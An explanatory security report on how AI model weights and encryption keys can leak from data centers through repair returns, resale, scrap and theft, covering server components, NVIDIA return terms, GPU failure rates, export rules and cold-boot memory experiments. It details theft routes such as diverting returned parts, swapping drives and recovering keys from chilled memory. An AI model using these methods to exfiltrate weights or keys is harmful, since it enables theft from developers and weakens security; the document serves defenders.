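# How AI model weights can leave a data center on repaired, resold or discarded hardware

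## Where weights and keys sit in AI hardware, and how that hardware leaves

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Large models have hundreds of billions of them or more, and anyone who loads the full set into suitable processors can run the model. Companies that sell access to their models mostly keep the weights secret, but they have to store them on drives, in memory chips and inside the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the computing. The same kinds of hardware hold encryption keys, the short secret numbers used to unscramble data. When this equipment breaks or goes out of date, the owner sends it back to the manufacturer, sells it or scraps it, along with any data still on it. Engineers call the leftover data "data remanence" and the process of making it unrecoverable "sanitization."

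### Why a copy is enough

Someone who steals the finished weights of a leading AI model avoids the cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs computing power to run the model, which the report put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and the architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together. It might be possible to infer the architecture from the weights.

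A follow-up, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), compares this with the theft of research ideas. A stolen training method is of little use to a group without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but a stolen weight file gives what RAND calls "immediate, deployable capability", because the new holder can run the model or train it further straight away.

The theft also leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. RAND counts the size of frontier models as a help to the defender, since terabytes are easier to monitor than a short document. That is a good argument for transfers over a network, but it applies much less to a drive that is carried or shipped out, which network monitoring doesn't detect.

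### How large a model is

A model's size in storage is its number of weights times the bytes each weight takes. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes a shift from the four- and eight-byte numbers used in scientific computing to two-byte and, increasingly, one-byte formats.

A model with one trillion weights takes up 1 terabyte (TB) at one byte per weight. It takes up 2 TB at two bytes per weight and 500 gigabytes (GB) at half a byte, a format that some current GPUs also support. A 7.68 TB solid-state drive, a common size in servers, can hold seven copies of the 1 TB version. If eight GPUs split that version evenly, each holds 125 GB.

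### An AI server, part by part

When a part leaves a data center, the first consideration is whether its memory is volatile, meaning that it loses its contents without power. Dell's *Statement of Volatility* for the PowerEdge XE8545, a GPU server from 2021, classifies that machine's chips individually as volatile or non-volatile, but it does not cover GPUs or network switches. NVIDIA lists the main parts of a newer machine, the DGX B300, which weighs 168 kilograms and has eight GPUs.

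Each GPU in the B300 comes with 288 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is ordinary working memory (DRAM) stacked in layers and sealed into the same package as the processor. HBM holds a model's weights while the model is answering requests. Guo and Tomlinson explain that the weights must be close to the processor because it must often read them again for each token it produces. One GPU usually holds only a shard, the part of the weights assigned to it. The cloud company Vultr describes tensor parallelism, the usual arrangement inside an eight-GPU server, as weight sharding across the GPUs. A model with up to about 288 billion one-byte weights could, however, fit on a single GPU. HBM is volatile, meaning it loses its contents when the power is cut. The GPU's firmware, the built-in software that starts it up, survives a power cut, but there is ordinarily no reason for it to contain weights.

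It is unclear how useful a single shard would be to a thief. RAND raises a similar question about attackers who extract part of a model by querying it, but leaves it open.

The server's main memory modules sit next to the GPUs. The older DGX B200 has 2 TB of DRAM on 32 modules, according to NVIDIA, or 64 GB per module. Weights commonly pass through this memory on their way from a drive to the GPUs, and copies can remain there. The memory also holds the keys to any encrypted drive that the operating system is unlocking in software. DRAM loses its data over a short time after the power goes, and more slowly when cold, although Dell defines volatile parts as losing their data immediately.

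The local solid-state drives are the first parts that keep weights when the power is off. The B300 has eight cache drives of 3.84 TB each, which store data so that the server doesn't have to fetch it over the network every time. Any one of them could hold the whole 1 TB model, but NVIDIA configures them as a RAID 0 array, as it did in the B200. RAID 0 splits each file into small pieces spread across all eight drives, so a 1 TB model leaves about 125 GB of fragments on each drive.

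The B200's two 1.92 TB boot drives, by contrast, form a RAID 1 array, so each drive mirrors the other and is readable by itself. They normally hold the operating system, logs and settings, often including passwords and sometimes keys. But they are large enough for the example model, and an engineer in a hurry may put a copy there. RAND warns about such copies, for instance a researcher's temporary copy or a forgotten file left over from training.

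Then there are the small chips. The Dell list runs to dozens of them, down to the microcontrollers in the power supplies, and most contain only firmware or factory data. A few deserve more attention:

- The baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer through which administrators control the server remotely, has 8 GB of flash. Programs running on the server cannot write to it in normal operation, so weights should not end up there. Its settings and login credentials can. On the DGX B300 the BMC sits on a replaceable module and can therefore leave without the rest of the server.
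- The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip whose stated purpose in the list is "Storage of encryption keys". Its capacity there is 128 bytes, enough for four keys of the usual 256-bit length.
- A drive controller card has 8 GB of backup flash. If the power fails, the card copies into this flash whatever data was waiting in its cache. A card that looks like plumbing can in this way retain a piece of a file, which might be a piece of a model.

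The network switch is similar to the BMC. Weights pass through it when a server loads a model, but each packet spends only a tiny fraction of a second in a volatile buffer. The switch's own software and configuration stay in flash, and the configuration typically includes administrator credentials and network keys.

The weights are normally kept in shared storage behind the servers. Guo and Tomlinson describe several tiers, from fast local drives to object storage, which is cheaper and can scale to exabytes. Training also saves frequent checkpoints, snapshots of the unfinished model from which a run can restart after a fault, so this storage may contain the finished weights and many near-complete versions of them. Large storage systems usually spread each file over many drives, so a drive pulled from one holds fragments of many files. A drive from a backup set, a workstation or a small storage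 server is more likely to hold the complete file.

The table gives the capacities from these machines, with a 7.68 TB drive for the shared storage, and compares them with the 1 TB model.

| Part | Keeps data without power? | Capacity | Normal contents | Most of a 1 TB model it could carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU with HBM | No (firmware: yes) | 288 GB | One shard of the weights | 29%; 12.5% in an even split |
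| DRAM module | No | 64 GB | Weights in passing, keys in use | 6% |
| Local cache drive | Yes | 3.84 TB | Weights and other working data | All; 12.5% under RAID 0 |
| Boot drive | Yes | 1.92 TB | Operating system, credentials, sometimes keys | All |
| Controller card's backup flash | Yes | 8 GB | Empty, or data caught by a power cut | Under 1% |
| BMC flash | Yes | 8 GB | Firmware, settings, credentials | Under 1%, and not normally any |
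| TPM | Yes | 128 bytes | Keys | None |
| Network switch | Flash: yes; buffers: no | Varies | Configuration, credentials, network keys | Normally none |
| Shared-storage drive | Yes | 7.68 TB | Weights, checkpoints, training data | All, seven times over |

Drives therefore pose the main risk of weights leaving the data center. A GPU holds at most a shard of a model this large, and its memory is already losing data when a technician removes the card. The management and security chips are far too small to hold weights, but they matter because they store keys and passwords.

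### What encryption changes

Encryption of stored data scrambles everything on its way to the drive, using a key, and unscrambles it on the way back. A typical key is 256 bits long, or 32 bytes. Without it the contents of the drive look like random noise, and trying all possible keys is hopeless. With it, the whole terabyte comes back. So once a drive is encrypted, what its loss reveals depends on where the key is. If the key sits inside the drive and the drive applies it for anyone who plugs it in, the encryption protects nothing. If the key is in the server's TPM, a drive that leaves alone is unreadable, but one that leaves inside its server may not be. A key saved on the boot drive fails as soon as both drives reach the same person. And if the key lives on a separate machine that stays behind, a thief could take the entire server and, once the memory has faded, have only noise. (Real systems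 often encrypt one key with another, which adds steps to this reasoning but does not change it.)

The B300's cache drives are self-encrypting. NVIDIA describes the boot drives as "software encryptable", so encrypting them is up to the operator.

Encrypting the drives does not protect weights in use, because the GPU normally needs them unencrypted. According to the trade publication SecurityWeek, RAND proposes making confidential computing standard, so that decrypted data exists only inside a heavily protected enclave of the hardware.

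RAND also argues that encryption alone cannot stop an attacker with physical access, because the attacker can plant a device or program that captures the key when a legitimate user next logs in. This applies fully to a server that comes back from repair, but matters less for hardware that has left for good, because no legitimate user will log in to it again.

### The ways out, and who waits along them

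Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware failures occur "daily, sometimes hourly" at the density of a modern AI data center. Many failed parts are under warranty or a support contract, and the standard procedure is a repair return, in which the customer ships the part to the vendor and receives a replacement. The part then passes through a courier, a depot and perhaps a subcontractor's test bench. Outsiders would struggle to pick out a particular part along this route, but depot employees, or anyone who has recruited one, would not.

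Failed parts are also the hardest to wipe. NVIDIA's secure deletion procedure for DGX B200 drives does more than delete files or reformat, but it begins with booting the server from an installation disk. The procedure cannot wipe a drive that no longer responds, even though the drive's flash chips may still hold data.

Sometimes the vendor's technician comes to the machine instead. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Service Manual* has procedures for replacing cache drives, boot drives and network cards one at a time. Unless the owner keeps the old part, the technician takes it away. The threat here is the technician or whoever is paying the technician. RAND notes that maintenance and support staff can reach sensitive systems with full authorization.

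Resale makes hardware available to anyone. Working servers and drives keep a market value, and a dealer or disposal contractor may resell them several times. A chance buyer who finds an unencrypted drive needs a cheap adapter and free recovery software to read it. Even the lowest of RAND's five classes of attacker, an individual with a few days and up to $1,000, could do this. A chance buyer is unlikely to find a model, because most used drives never held one. But a criminal group in the third class, with about ten professionals and $1 million, could buy whole lots from a dealer known to serve an AI company.

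Scrap is similar but cheaper. Recyclers' employees and people who search through waste can pick up parts that the owner has written off and probably stopped counting.

Theft can happen at any of these stages, from a loading dock, a truck or a warehouse. The thief may want only the hardware. RAND mentions a data facility in Chicago where attackers overpowered the guard and took server equipment worth thousands of dollars. It was the facility's fourth break-in in two years. Such stolen equipment tends to end up on the second-hand market, with its data still readable if nobody encrypted it.

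A state intelligence service can use all of these routes and get past obstacles that stop other attackers. It can gather the eight drives of a striped array from different sellers. To get the key, it can attack a security chip in a laboratory with acid, electromagnetic probes or lasers. RAND considers these methods difficult but within reach of skilled state actors. The service could even own the disposal contractor. RAND's examples of supply chain attacks include Operation Rubicon, in which American and German intelligence secretly bought the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG and read other countries' secret messages for decades. The top class of attacker in RAND's scheme has the equivalent of 1,000 specialists and up to $1 billion for a single operation, so it could easily afford to buy a recycling firm.

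### Discarded equipment in RAND's list of attacks

*Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Waste disposal is not a separate entry, although a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells names "electronic waste disposal" among the access points for physical attacks. RAND covers it in a short paragraph of the appendix under "Direct physical access to sensitive systems", next to break-ins and impersonation. RAND calls it a common point of access and writes that storage devices thrown away without wiping or destruction give an attacker "an easy and low-risk opportunity". Neither of the two real-world examples that follow involves discarded hardware. One is a mechanic with a USB device in the Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear program, and the other is fake janitors who installed keyloggers at a London bank.

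RAND mentions discarded drives a second time under "Additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data", where it says there are multiple examples of companies that failed to destroy the data on drives before disposing of them. So the law firm's summary is right that the report mentions the subject, but RAND gives it a few sentences, and repair returns and resale get no entry either.

RAND's 2026 follow-up, which concerns research ideas rather than weights, includes "Removal of devices and storage" as one of its 44 entries. In the findings, RAND links this entry to work in homes, coworking spaces and conference venues, but does not mention repair depots or recyclers in that context.

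The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about how feasible digital attacks are, but their answers about physical attacks varied widely. RAND also cites a collection of more than 20,000 American data breaches, almost 12 percent of which involved some physical element, but cautions that the collection may define "physical" differently than its report does.

RAND reports one definite leak of a frontier model's weights and a second that arguably counts. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral, and in both cases the files appeared online and the leak could not be undone. Neither RAND nor Guo and Tomlinson name a theft of weights through a repaired, resold or scrapped part. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of never became public. A person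 who reads a discarded drive at home also leaves no trace in the former owner's logs.

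## A failed GPU sent back to NVIDIA for repair

NVIDIA publishes its terms for returning broken parts, so a part can be traced most of the way from the server to the repair bench. Suppose a GPU in one of NVIDIA's own DGX servers starts reporting memory errors while serving a model. Its HBM holds an eighth of the weights. The operator wants a working replacement as soon as possible, and NVIDIA expects the broken GPU to be returned.

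### From support case to repair bench

The operator first opens a support case through a web portal, by phone or by email. NVIDIA begins a return only after one of its engineers confirms that the customer is entitled to support and that the part needs replacing. DGX owners usually have a support contract, since NVIDIA (2020) required one with the purchase.

Diagnosing a failed GPU can give outsiders access to the server before anyone removes the hardware. Under NVIDIA's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023), customers agree to give the company the access it reasonably needs, which can include a remote connection to the servers and visits to the building.

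On some GPUs of the H100 generation, the diagnosis can also make a return unnecessary, because NVIDIA can permanently disable a faulty memory channel by setting fuses inside the chip, and the GPU keeps working. This repair changed the measurements that software checks during attestation, the procedure for confirming that a GPU is genuine and unaltered. Older drivers rejected the new values, so a repaired GPU appeared to have been tampered with until the operator updated the driver.

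If the part does have to go back, NVIDIA ships a replacement by the next business day, possibly before it receives the old part. NVIDIA also decides whether the return covers a single part or the whole machine. If the whole machine goes back, its drives and security chip may go with it, which would put a drive and the key that unlocks it in the same shipment.

The replacement comes with packaging and a return label, and the customer has ten days from delivery to hand the old part to the carrier. After that, NVIDIA treats the replacement as a purchase and invoices the customer at the current list price, unless it has agreed in writing to an extension or a waiver. An operator worried about a particular GPU can therefore keep it by paying for the new one. But relying on this is risky, because failing to return parts can also excuse NVIDIA from its duties under the contract.

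The same terms make the customer responsible for removing data "as you deem appropriate" before sending anything back. NVIDIA accepts no liability for data the customer chooses to leave. This rule is reasonable for a part that still works, but less helpful for a drive that no longer responds to commands or a GPU that no longer starts. With such a GPU, the operator can only rely on the loss of power to clear the memory.

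When a failed GPU reaches NVIDIA, engineers try to reproduce the fault that the customer saw and find its root cause, according to NVIDIA's *RMA Process*, a 2023 guide for data center GPUs. ("RMA" stands for return material authorization, the industry's term for a repair return.) This work doesn't require anyone to look for customer data, but the part is powered on among people with the tools and training to read any data left on it. NVIDIA also reserves the right to use refurbished parts for repairs, which suggests that some returned parts end up in other customers' servers.

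NVIDIA's handling of any data it receives is harder to establish. In *Questions*, a thread on the company's developer forum, the owner of a failed DGX Spark, a small desktop machine, asked about the data handling policy for returns. The owner was first told to open a support ticket. After the owner asked again, someone who appears to work for NVIDIA replied that the company would completely wipe the drive once the unit arrived. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is a forum post about a desktop product, and the drive would still be readable in transit.

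### Server makers, couriers and technicians

Many NVIDIA GPUs are in servers that other companies built. NVIDIA's *Enterprise Solution Support Terms and Conditions* (2025) offer troubleshooting help for these, but the customer has to arrange the hardware replacement with the server maker, so at least one more company is involved. The same terms apply the ten-day rule to NVIDIA's network equipment, and a switch may have administrator credentials in its flash memory.

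NVIDIA has more than 50 service centers worldwide, according to its *Value Add Support Services*, and in some jurisdictions an agent does the work on its behalf. The customer's duty ends once the carrier has the box, which makes later thefts harder for the operator to notice. If an employee steals a failed part instead of shipping it, the operator will probably find out when it receives an invoice for the replacement. If the part disappears in transit, the operator owes nothing and may never hear about it. If someone at a depot copies a drive and puts it back, every record still looks correct.

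For an extra fee, an engineer comes to the site instead, within four hours of the completed diagnostic test in regions where NVIDIA offers this. Customers can replace some parts themselves. NVIDIA's service manual for the DGX H100 has chapters on replacing cache drives, boot drives, memory modules, network cards and the Trusted Platform Module, but none on replacing a GPU. Customers who remove the machine's case to service it themselves lose their support. So a customer with a failed GPU probably has to either have a technician visit or ship more than the GPU alone.

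A visiting technician has a legitimate reason to open the server and leave with a part. A dishonest one could report a healthy drive as failed and take it, or could hand over a broken drive brought from elsewhere and keep the real one. Checking the removed part's serial number against the inventory, and again against the return label, would catch both. It would not catch a technician who connects a device and copies data, so security plans often call for escorts or for two people in the room.

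Operators can avoid some of the hurry by buying spare parts and keeping them on site. But NVIDIA covers spares under the same return service, so an operator that hasn't paid to keep failed parts still sends the broken one back when it replaces the spare it used.

### Paying to keep the part

NVIDIA sells services that let customers keep failed parts instead of returning them. NVIDIA's *Media Retention Services* (2020), a datasheet for the DGX A100, describes two versions, and the company's current support pages list the same two. Solid State Drive Media Retention covers failed solid-state drives and is available only for DGX systems. Comprehensive Media Retention covers defective parts from anywhere in the covered system, including GPUs, and is also available for network switches. Both require an active support contract. NVIDIA's *Media Retention Service Programs Datasheet* lists an earlier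 comprehensive version for the DGX-1, which is several generations old.

NVIDIA says it offers the services because of the "possibility of sensitive data being kept within their system memory." This cautious sales description does not establish that a GPU in a shipping box has any data left in its HBM.

Drives-only and comprehensive retention are both paid extras, so by default failed parts go back to NVIDIA. Aztek Computers' *Nvidia DGX H200 8X 141GB* lists the drives-only version for one eight-GPU DGX H200 at $4,938.08, and CompSource's *DGX H200 8X 141GB EXT* lists the comprehensive version at $103,452.73. That is about 21 times as much, although the two listings may cover different lengths of time. The comprehensive version probably costs more because the customer keeps GPUs that NVIDIA could otherwise repair and use again.

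If an operator is mainly worried about the weights, the cheap version removes most of the risk because it covers the drives. It still exposes one shard in each GPU, if that survives, along with credentials, which the operator can change, and keys, which are of little use without the drives. The comprehensive version makes more sense if the operator expects a state intelligence service to patiently collect parts, or does not want to decide part by part.

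The large server makers have similar options. Dell sells "Keep Your Hard Drive" and "Keep Your Component," and HPE sells "Defective Media Retention" for drives and a comprehensive version for other parts. With any of these options, the customer accumulates broken hardware that someone has to store and destroy.

### Which chips keep data without power

An operator deciding what to send back needs to know what is on the board. Vendors list the chips in documents called statements of volatility, which are useful but need careful reading.

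In its list for the PowerEdge XE8545, Dell describes each chip's purpose and whether user programs or the operating system can write to it in normal operation. They can't write to most of the non-volatile chips, as expected for firmware. A few small ones still hold data specific to the owner's machine. A battery-backed memory stores the password for the startup settings, and a flash chip in the front panel keeps the machine's service tag and copies of its event log. Dell also lists an internal USB key, a general-purpose drive of varying size. Users can write to it, so it can contain any files they saved there.

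A chip marked "no" in Dell's list can still hold user data. Dell marks the backup flash on the drive controller "no" because programs cannot write to it directly, but in a power cut the flash stores cached data from the user's files.

Supermicro's statement of volatility (2023) for a server that it builds for the software company Nutanix covers this more directly, with a column headed "User Data." Every non-volatile chip on the list is marked "no," and the only "yes" is for the BMC's working memory, which is cleared by two seconds without mains power. But Supermicro does not define user data, so the list does not establish that the board is safe to send away once it has been unplugged. A BMC has to keep its network settings and passwords when the power is off, or administrators would have to enter them again after every outage. The "no" therefore probably means that a chip holds no user files,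 and it could still hold the customer's settings and passwords.

Supermicro's list also gives a way to clear each chip. The operator can clear the startup firmware and the BMC's flash with a software utility, but several of the smaller chips need a "programmer," a device that connects to the chip and rewrites it. Few operators will use one on a failed board with a ten-day deadline.

Neither list includes GPUs. Dell leaves out components the buyer chose as options and directs customers to separate documents for them. NVIDIA issues its own "letters of volatility" on request. In the forum thread *Letter of Vloatility* [sic], a customer who asked about two network cards learned that such a letter covers the types of memory on the card, whether the card retains user data and how to sanitize it. It is best to request the letter before the first GPU fails.

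### How many GPUs fail

The best-known figures come from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If that rate is typical, there would be about 9 such GPU and memory interruptions a year for every 100 GPUs, or about 25 a day in a cluster of 100,000.

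Newer data from Meta appear to show a lower failure rate. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring job with about 32,000 GPUs. Of the 678 interruptions they list, 155 came from HBM and 50 from faulty GPU computation. Assuming eight GPUs per server, these two categories come to about 3% of GPUs a year. That figure leaves out some GPU faults that Meta filed under "PCIe device," its second-largest category. Computation faults used to be the top cause, and Salpekar and colleagues credit the drop to work on specific failure modes and aggressive isolation of malfunctioning GPUs.

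The improvement may disappear at larger scale. Salpekar and colleagues also write that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. If the causes occurred in the same proportions, about 24 of those would be GPU or HBM faults, almost exactly the old rate.

The sample for the newer B200 is much smaller. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 of these GPUs over 55 days in 2025 and reports 17 failures, ten of which produced error codes pointing to a GPU. With only ten events, the true rate could easily be half or double the observed rate.

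| Source | GPUs | GPU and HBM faults | Faults per 100 GPUs a year | Faults a day in a cluster of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 | 220 in 54 days | 9 | 25 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, measured job | About 32,000 | 205 of 678 interruptions | 3 | 9 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, rate at 100,000 GPUs | 100,000 | 30% of 80 a day, if the mix is the same | 9 | 24 |
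| Lablup | 504 | 10 in 55 days | 13 | 36 |

Some interruptions can be fixed without replacing the GPU. The remedies in Lablup's table of error codes are to restart the job, reset the GPU or reboot the server. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures, separates those after which training can resume on the same hardware from those that first require a reset, a repair or a replacement. It cites two very different figures for the share in the first group. Restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, while a study of 256 GPUs found that restarting the training processes could resolve 73%. The remaining failures include some that needed only a GPU reset, so only part of them lead to a GPU leaving the data center.

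Bad machines also tend to fail more than once. Meta traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven servers, and at Lablup, three of 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job. Counting interruptions therefore overstates the number of distinct broken parts. But it also misses GPUs that fail a routine check between jobs or become slow, and some of these go back to the vendor too.

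*ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month in its AI clusters, and that many of the failures required vendor repair. These rates are for hardware in general, not GPUs alone.

None of these sources gives the number of GPUs returned. If one in ten of the 25 daily events ended in a return, the operator of 100,000 GPUs would ship two or three GPUs a day, or about 900 a year. At that volume, returns would be routine work for warehouse staff, and a security engineer could not realistically consider each one.

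Researchers disagree about which part of a GPU fails most. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), which analyzed two and a half years of errors on Delta, an American research system, found the memory more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU hardware. At Meta, the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is now the leading cause of interruptions. The answer has limited bearing on data security, because the memory leaves the data center with the processor and may still work when the processor has failed.

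Drives fail less often in these records, but Salpekar and colleagues attribute 30 interruptions to solid-state drives and describe a firmware bug that put a growing number of drives into read-only mode. A drive in that mode cannot be overwritten, but its contents may still be readable. If it held weights, sending it out would be riskier than sending out any of the failed GPUs.

Switches seem to be the smallest part of the problem. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba, where 0.051% of the switches that connect each rack had a critical error or crash each month. At that rate, an operator with 1,000 such switches would have about six of these failures a year.

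### The repair shops in Shenzhen

Companies other than NVIDIA and its partners can also repair these GPUs. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, describes around a dozen small companies in China that fix GPUs the United States does not allow NVIDIA to sell there. They work mainly on the H100, banned from sale in China since September 2022, and its predecessor, the A100. Buying, selling and repairing these GPUs is legal in China, but NVIDIA cannot legally service them, so owners rely on these companies.

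Reuters spoke to two of the firms, both in Shenzhen. One had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before it took on AI chips in late 2024. It now repairs up to 500 a month, for 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) each. The other says it can repair up to 200 a month and charges about 10 percent of the original selling price. At full capacity, the two would repair 8,400 GPUs a year. Industry sources told Reuters that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, which would mean a much higher failure rate than Meta's. That estimate comes from people in the trade, though, and some of the GPUs in China have been running around the clock for years.

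The work includes diagnosing and repairing faults in circuit boards and GPU memory, and replacing broken parts. The first firm also has a room for up to 256 servers, where it imitates customers' data centers to test its repairs. The data most directly at risk here belongs to Chinese companies, which hand their GPUs to a small local business that has no contract with NVIDIA.

A GPU that an American data center has written off as dead may be worth reviving for a couple of thousand dollars, and some of these shops revive hundreds a month. A thief therefore has a reason to divert failed GPUs even if nobody in the chain cares about weights. Operators also should not assume that a GPU's data has been erased because the GPU no longer works.

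### The export rule on replaced parts

US export restrictions on advanced AI chips also apply to replacement GPUs sent to operators outside the United States. To avoid needing a new license for every repair, suppliers can use License Exception RPL (section 740.10 of the export regulations), which allows one-for-one replacement of parts in equipment that reached its location lawfully. It is one of the few exceptions still available for restricted AI chips, according to *Restrictions on all License Exceptions* in the eCFR, the government's online text of the rules.

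Under the exemption described in eCFR's *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)*, the replaced part "must either be destroyed abroad or returned promptly" to the supplier or to a foreign firm that the supplier effectively controls. A separate paragraph allows the same choice when a whole defective unit is replaced. So an operator abroad may destroy a failed GPU without breaking this rule. The condition is presumably meant to stop one licensed GPU from becoming two, and destroying the old GPU does that as well as returning it.

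The section does not prescribe a method of destruction. It requires some exporters to keep a certification that the old item was destroyed or returned, but only for military items and certain detection equipment, which do not include AI chips. A supplier would still be wise to ask for proof, since it is responsible for meeting the condition.

Suppliers also cannot use the exemption for smuggled GPUs, which rules out the customers of the Shenzhen shops. They cannot use it to stockpile spares in another country either, although they may replenish spares that were authorized with the original equipment. An operator abroad without such a stock has to wait for each replacement to cross a border, and is under more pressure to ship the old part quickly.

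The support contract is the larger obstacle to destroying a failed GPU. Under NVIDIA's standard DGX terms, the customer has ten days to return the part, even where the law would allow the customer to shred it. To destroy the part instead, an operator must have comprehensive media retention, get a written waiver or pay list price for the replacement.

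## Cold-boot experiments: what ordinary memory keeps after power is cut

After the power is cut, ordinary memory modules take from a fraction of a second to a few minutes to lose their data at room temperature, and far longer if chilled first. Researchers have measured this delay many times since 2008, mainly because computers keep encryption keys in memory. The high-bandwidth memory on a GPU uses the same type of cell, but a thief cannot simply unplug it and move it to another machine.

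### How a memory cell loses its bit

A DRAM cell is essentially a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. Some blocks of a chip store 1 as a charged cell and 0 as an empty one, and other blocks do the reverse. The charge leaks away, so the computer has to refresh the memory by reading every cell and writing the same value back, typically every 32 or 64 milliseconds. When the power is cut, the refreshing stops and each cell drifts toward the value it has when empty, called its ground state.

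The refresh schedule has a wide safety margin because even rare errors are unacceptable in a working computer. Most cells keep the right value for much longer than 64 milliseconds, according to *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023). Cooling the chip extends this time because charge leaks more slowly.

### The 2008 experiments

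In *Lest We Remember* (2008), Halderman, Schoen and colleagues tested six computers made between 1999 and 2007. They filled part of the memory with a random-looking pattern, cut the power, restored it after a measured time and counted the bits that had changed. An error rate of 50% means total loss, since half the bits will match by chance.

At normal operating temperatures, between about 25 and 44 °C, the module that faded fastest lost all its data in about 2.5 seconds. The team gives an average of 35 seconds for the slowest, but it may have taken longer, because the team also found only 41% of the bits wrong in a 1999 Dell after a minute. The loss was slow at first, then rapid, then slow again. Newer modules tended to fade faster, which the team attributed to their denser cells.

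The researchers then chilled the modules in four of the machines to about −50 °C with spray from an ordinary air duster before cutting the power. The table shows the longest interval for each machine.

| Computer | Time without power | Wrong bits at operating temperature | Wrong bits at −50 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dell Dimension 4100 (1999) | 5 minutes | 50% | 0.000095% |
| Toshiba Portégé (2001) | 10 minutes | 50% | 0.000036% |
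| Dell Inspiron 5100 (2003) | 6 minutes | 42% | 0.00144% |
| IBM T43p (2006) | 80 seconds | 50% | 0.18% |

In a more extreme test, a module from the 1999 Dell spent an hour out of the computer in liquid nitrogen, at about −196 °C, and lost 0.17% of its bits. Halderman and colleagues also cite a 1978 experiment in which a DRAM chip in liquid nitrogen kept all its data for a week without refresh.

An attacker can use the delay in two ways. One is to restart the target computer with a small program that copies whatever is still in memory. This is called a cold-boot attack. The other is to move the memory modules to a second computer and read them there, which avoids any wiping the first computer does when it starts.

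### Why keys survive damage

A single wrong bit makes an encryption key useless, and guessing which bits are wrong quickly becomes impractical as errors increase. If a tenth of the ones in a 256-bit key have turned into zeros, an attacker who tries every plausible correction must test more than 2<sup>56</sup> (about 72 quadrillion) candidates.

But to save time, most encryption programs expand the key into a longer table, called a key schedule, and keep it in memory while the drive is unlocked. The table contains the key's information many times over, so Halderman and colleagues could treat it as an error-correcting code.

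The simplest case is DES, an older cipher with a 56-bit key. Each bit of the key appears about 14 times in the key schedule, so the attacker can infer it by comparing the copies. Nearly all damaged bits change toward the ground state, and fewer than 0.1% change the other way. In a block where empty cells mean 0, a surviving 1 is therefore much stronger evidence than a 0, and the attacker gives it more weight. Even if half of the charged cells have faded, the attacker has a more than 98% chance of recovering the whole key.

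AES, the usual cipher for drives today, repeats its key less plainly, but fixed formulas link the bytes of its schedule. In the 128-bit version, four bytes of the key determine three bytes of the next part of the schedule. The researchers ranked the possible values of each group of four by how well all seven bytes matched the damaged memory. They then combined the best guesses into full keys and checked these against the whole schedule. With 15% of the charged cells faded, recovering a key took a fraction of a second. With 30% faded, the method recovered about half of the keys within 30 seconds. RSA keys, which servers use to prove their identity, were harder to recover. A 2,048-bit key took a median of 4.5 seconds at 4% damage and 2.5 minutes at 6%.

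With these methods the team defeated several widely used drive encryption programs, including Microsoft's BitLocker and Apple's FileVault.

### Model weights are more fragile

Weights have no key schedule to repair them from, but a model can tolerate a few errors. Won, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021), in *DeepFreeze*, tried a cold-boot attack on small image-recognition models running on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, with an Intel accelerator plugged into it. The model files could be encrypted in storage, but the Pi had to decrypt them into its main memory before use. (The paper calls this memory SRAM, though a Raspberry Pi's main memory is DRAM.)

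At −30 °C the team recovered 99.96% of the memory's contents. About 0.04% of the weights were wrong, and the copied models lost at most 0.5% of their accuracy. Recovery fell to 99% at −20 °C and 62% at −10 °C. Repeating the attack and taking a majority vote did not help much, because the same cells tended to fail each time.

The team also tested the models at an error rate of about 1%, and some lost as much as 70% of their accuracy. An attacker can spot a weight that a flipped bit has made far too large or small, but the many weights with slight errors look ordinary. Won and colleagues recovered most of the accuracy by training the damaged copies on the original model's answers, which an attacker can do only with access to the original.

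So a thief may still be able to recover a key from a partly faded module when its copy of a model is already badly damaged. No one has tried the attack on a large model. At an error rate of 0.04%, a model with a trillion weights would have 400 million wrong ones, and the effect on its answers is hard to predict from results on image classifiers. To collect a 1 TB model, the thief would also need at least 16 modules of 64 GB, all cold at the same time.

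### Scrambled memory

The next generation of memory, DDR3, at first seemed safe from the attack, because researchers who tried it in 2013 got images that looked random. The images looked that way because the processor scrambles all data, combining it with a pseudorandom stream of bits on its way to memory and removing the stream when it reads the data back. Intel introduced scrambling to prevent the current spikes that long runs of identical bits cause.

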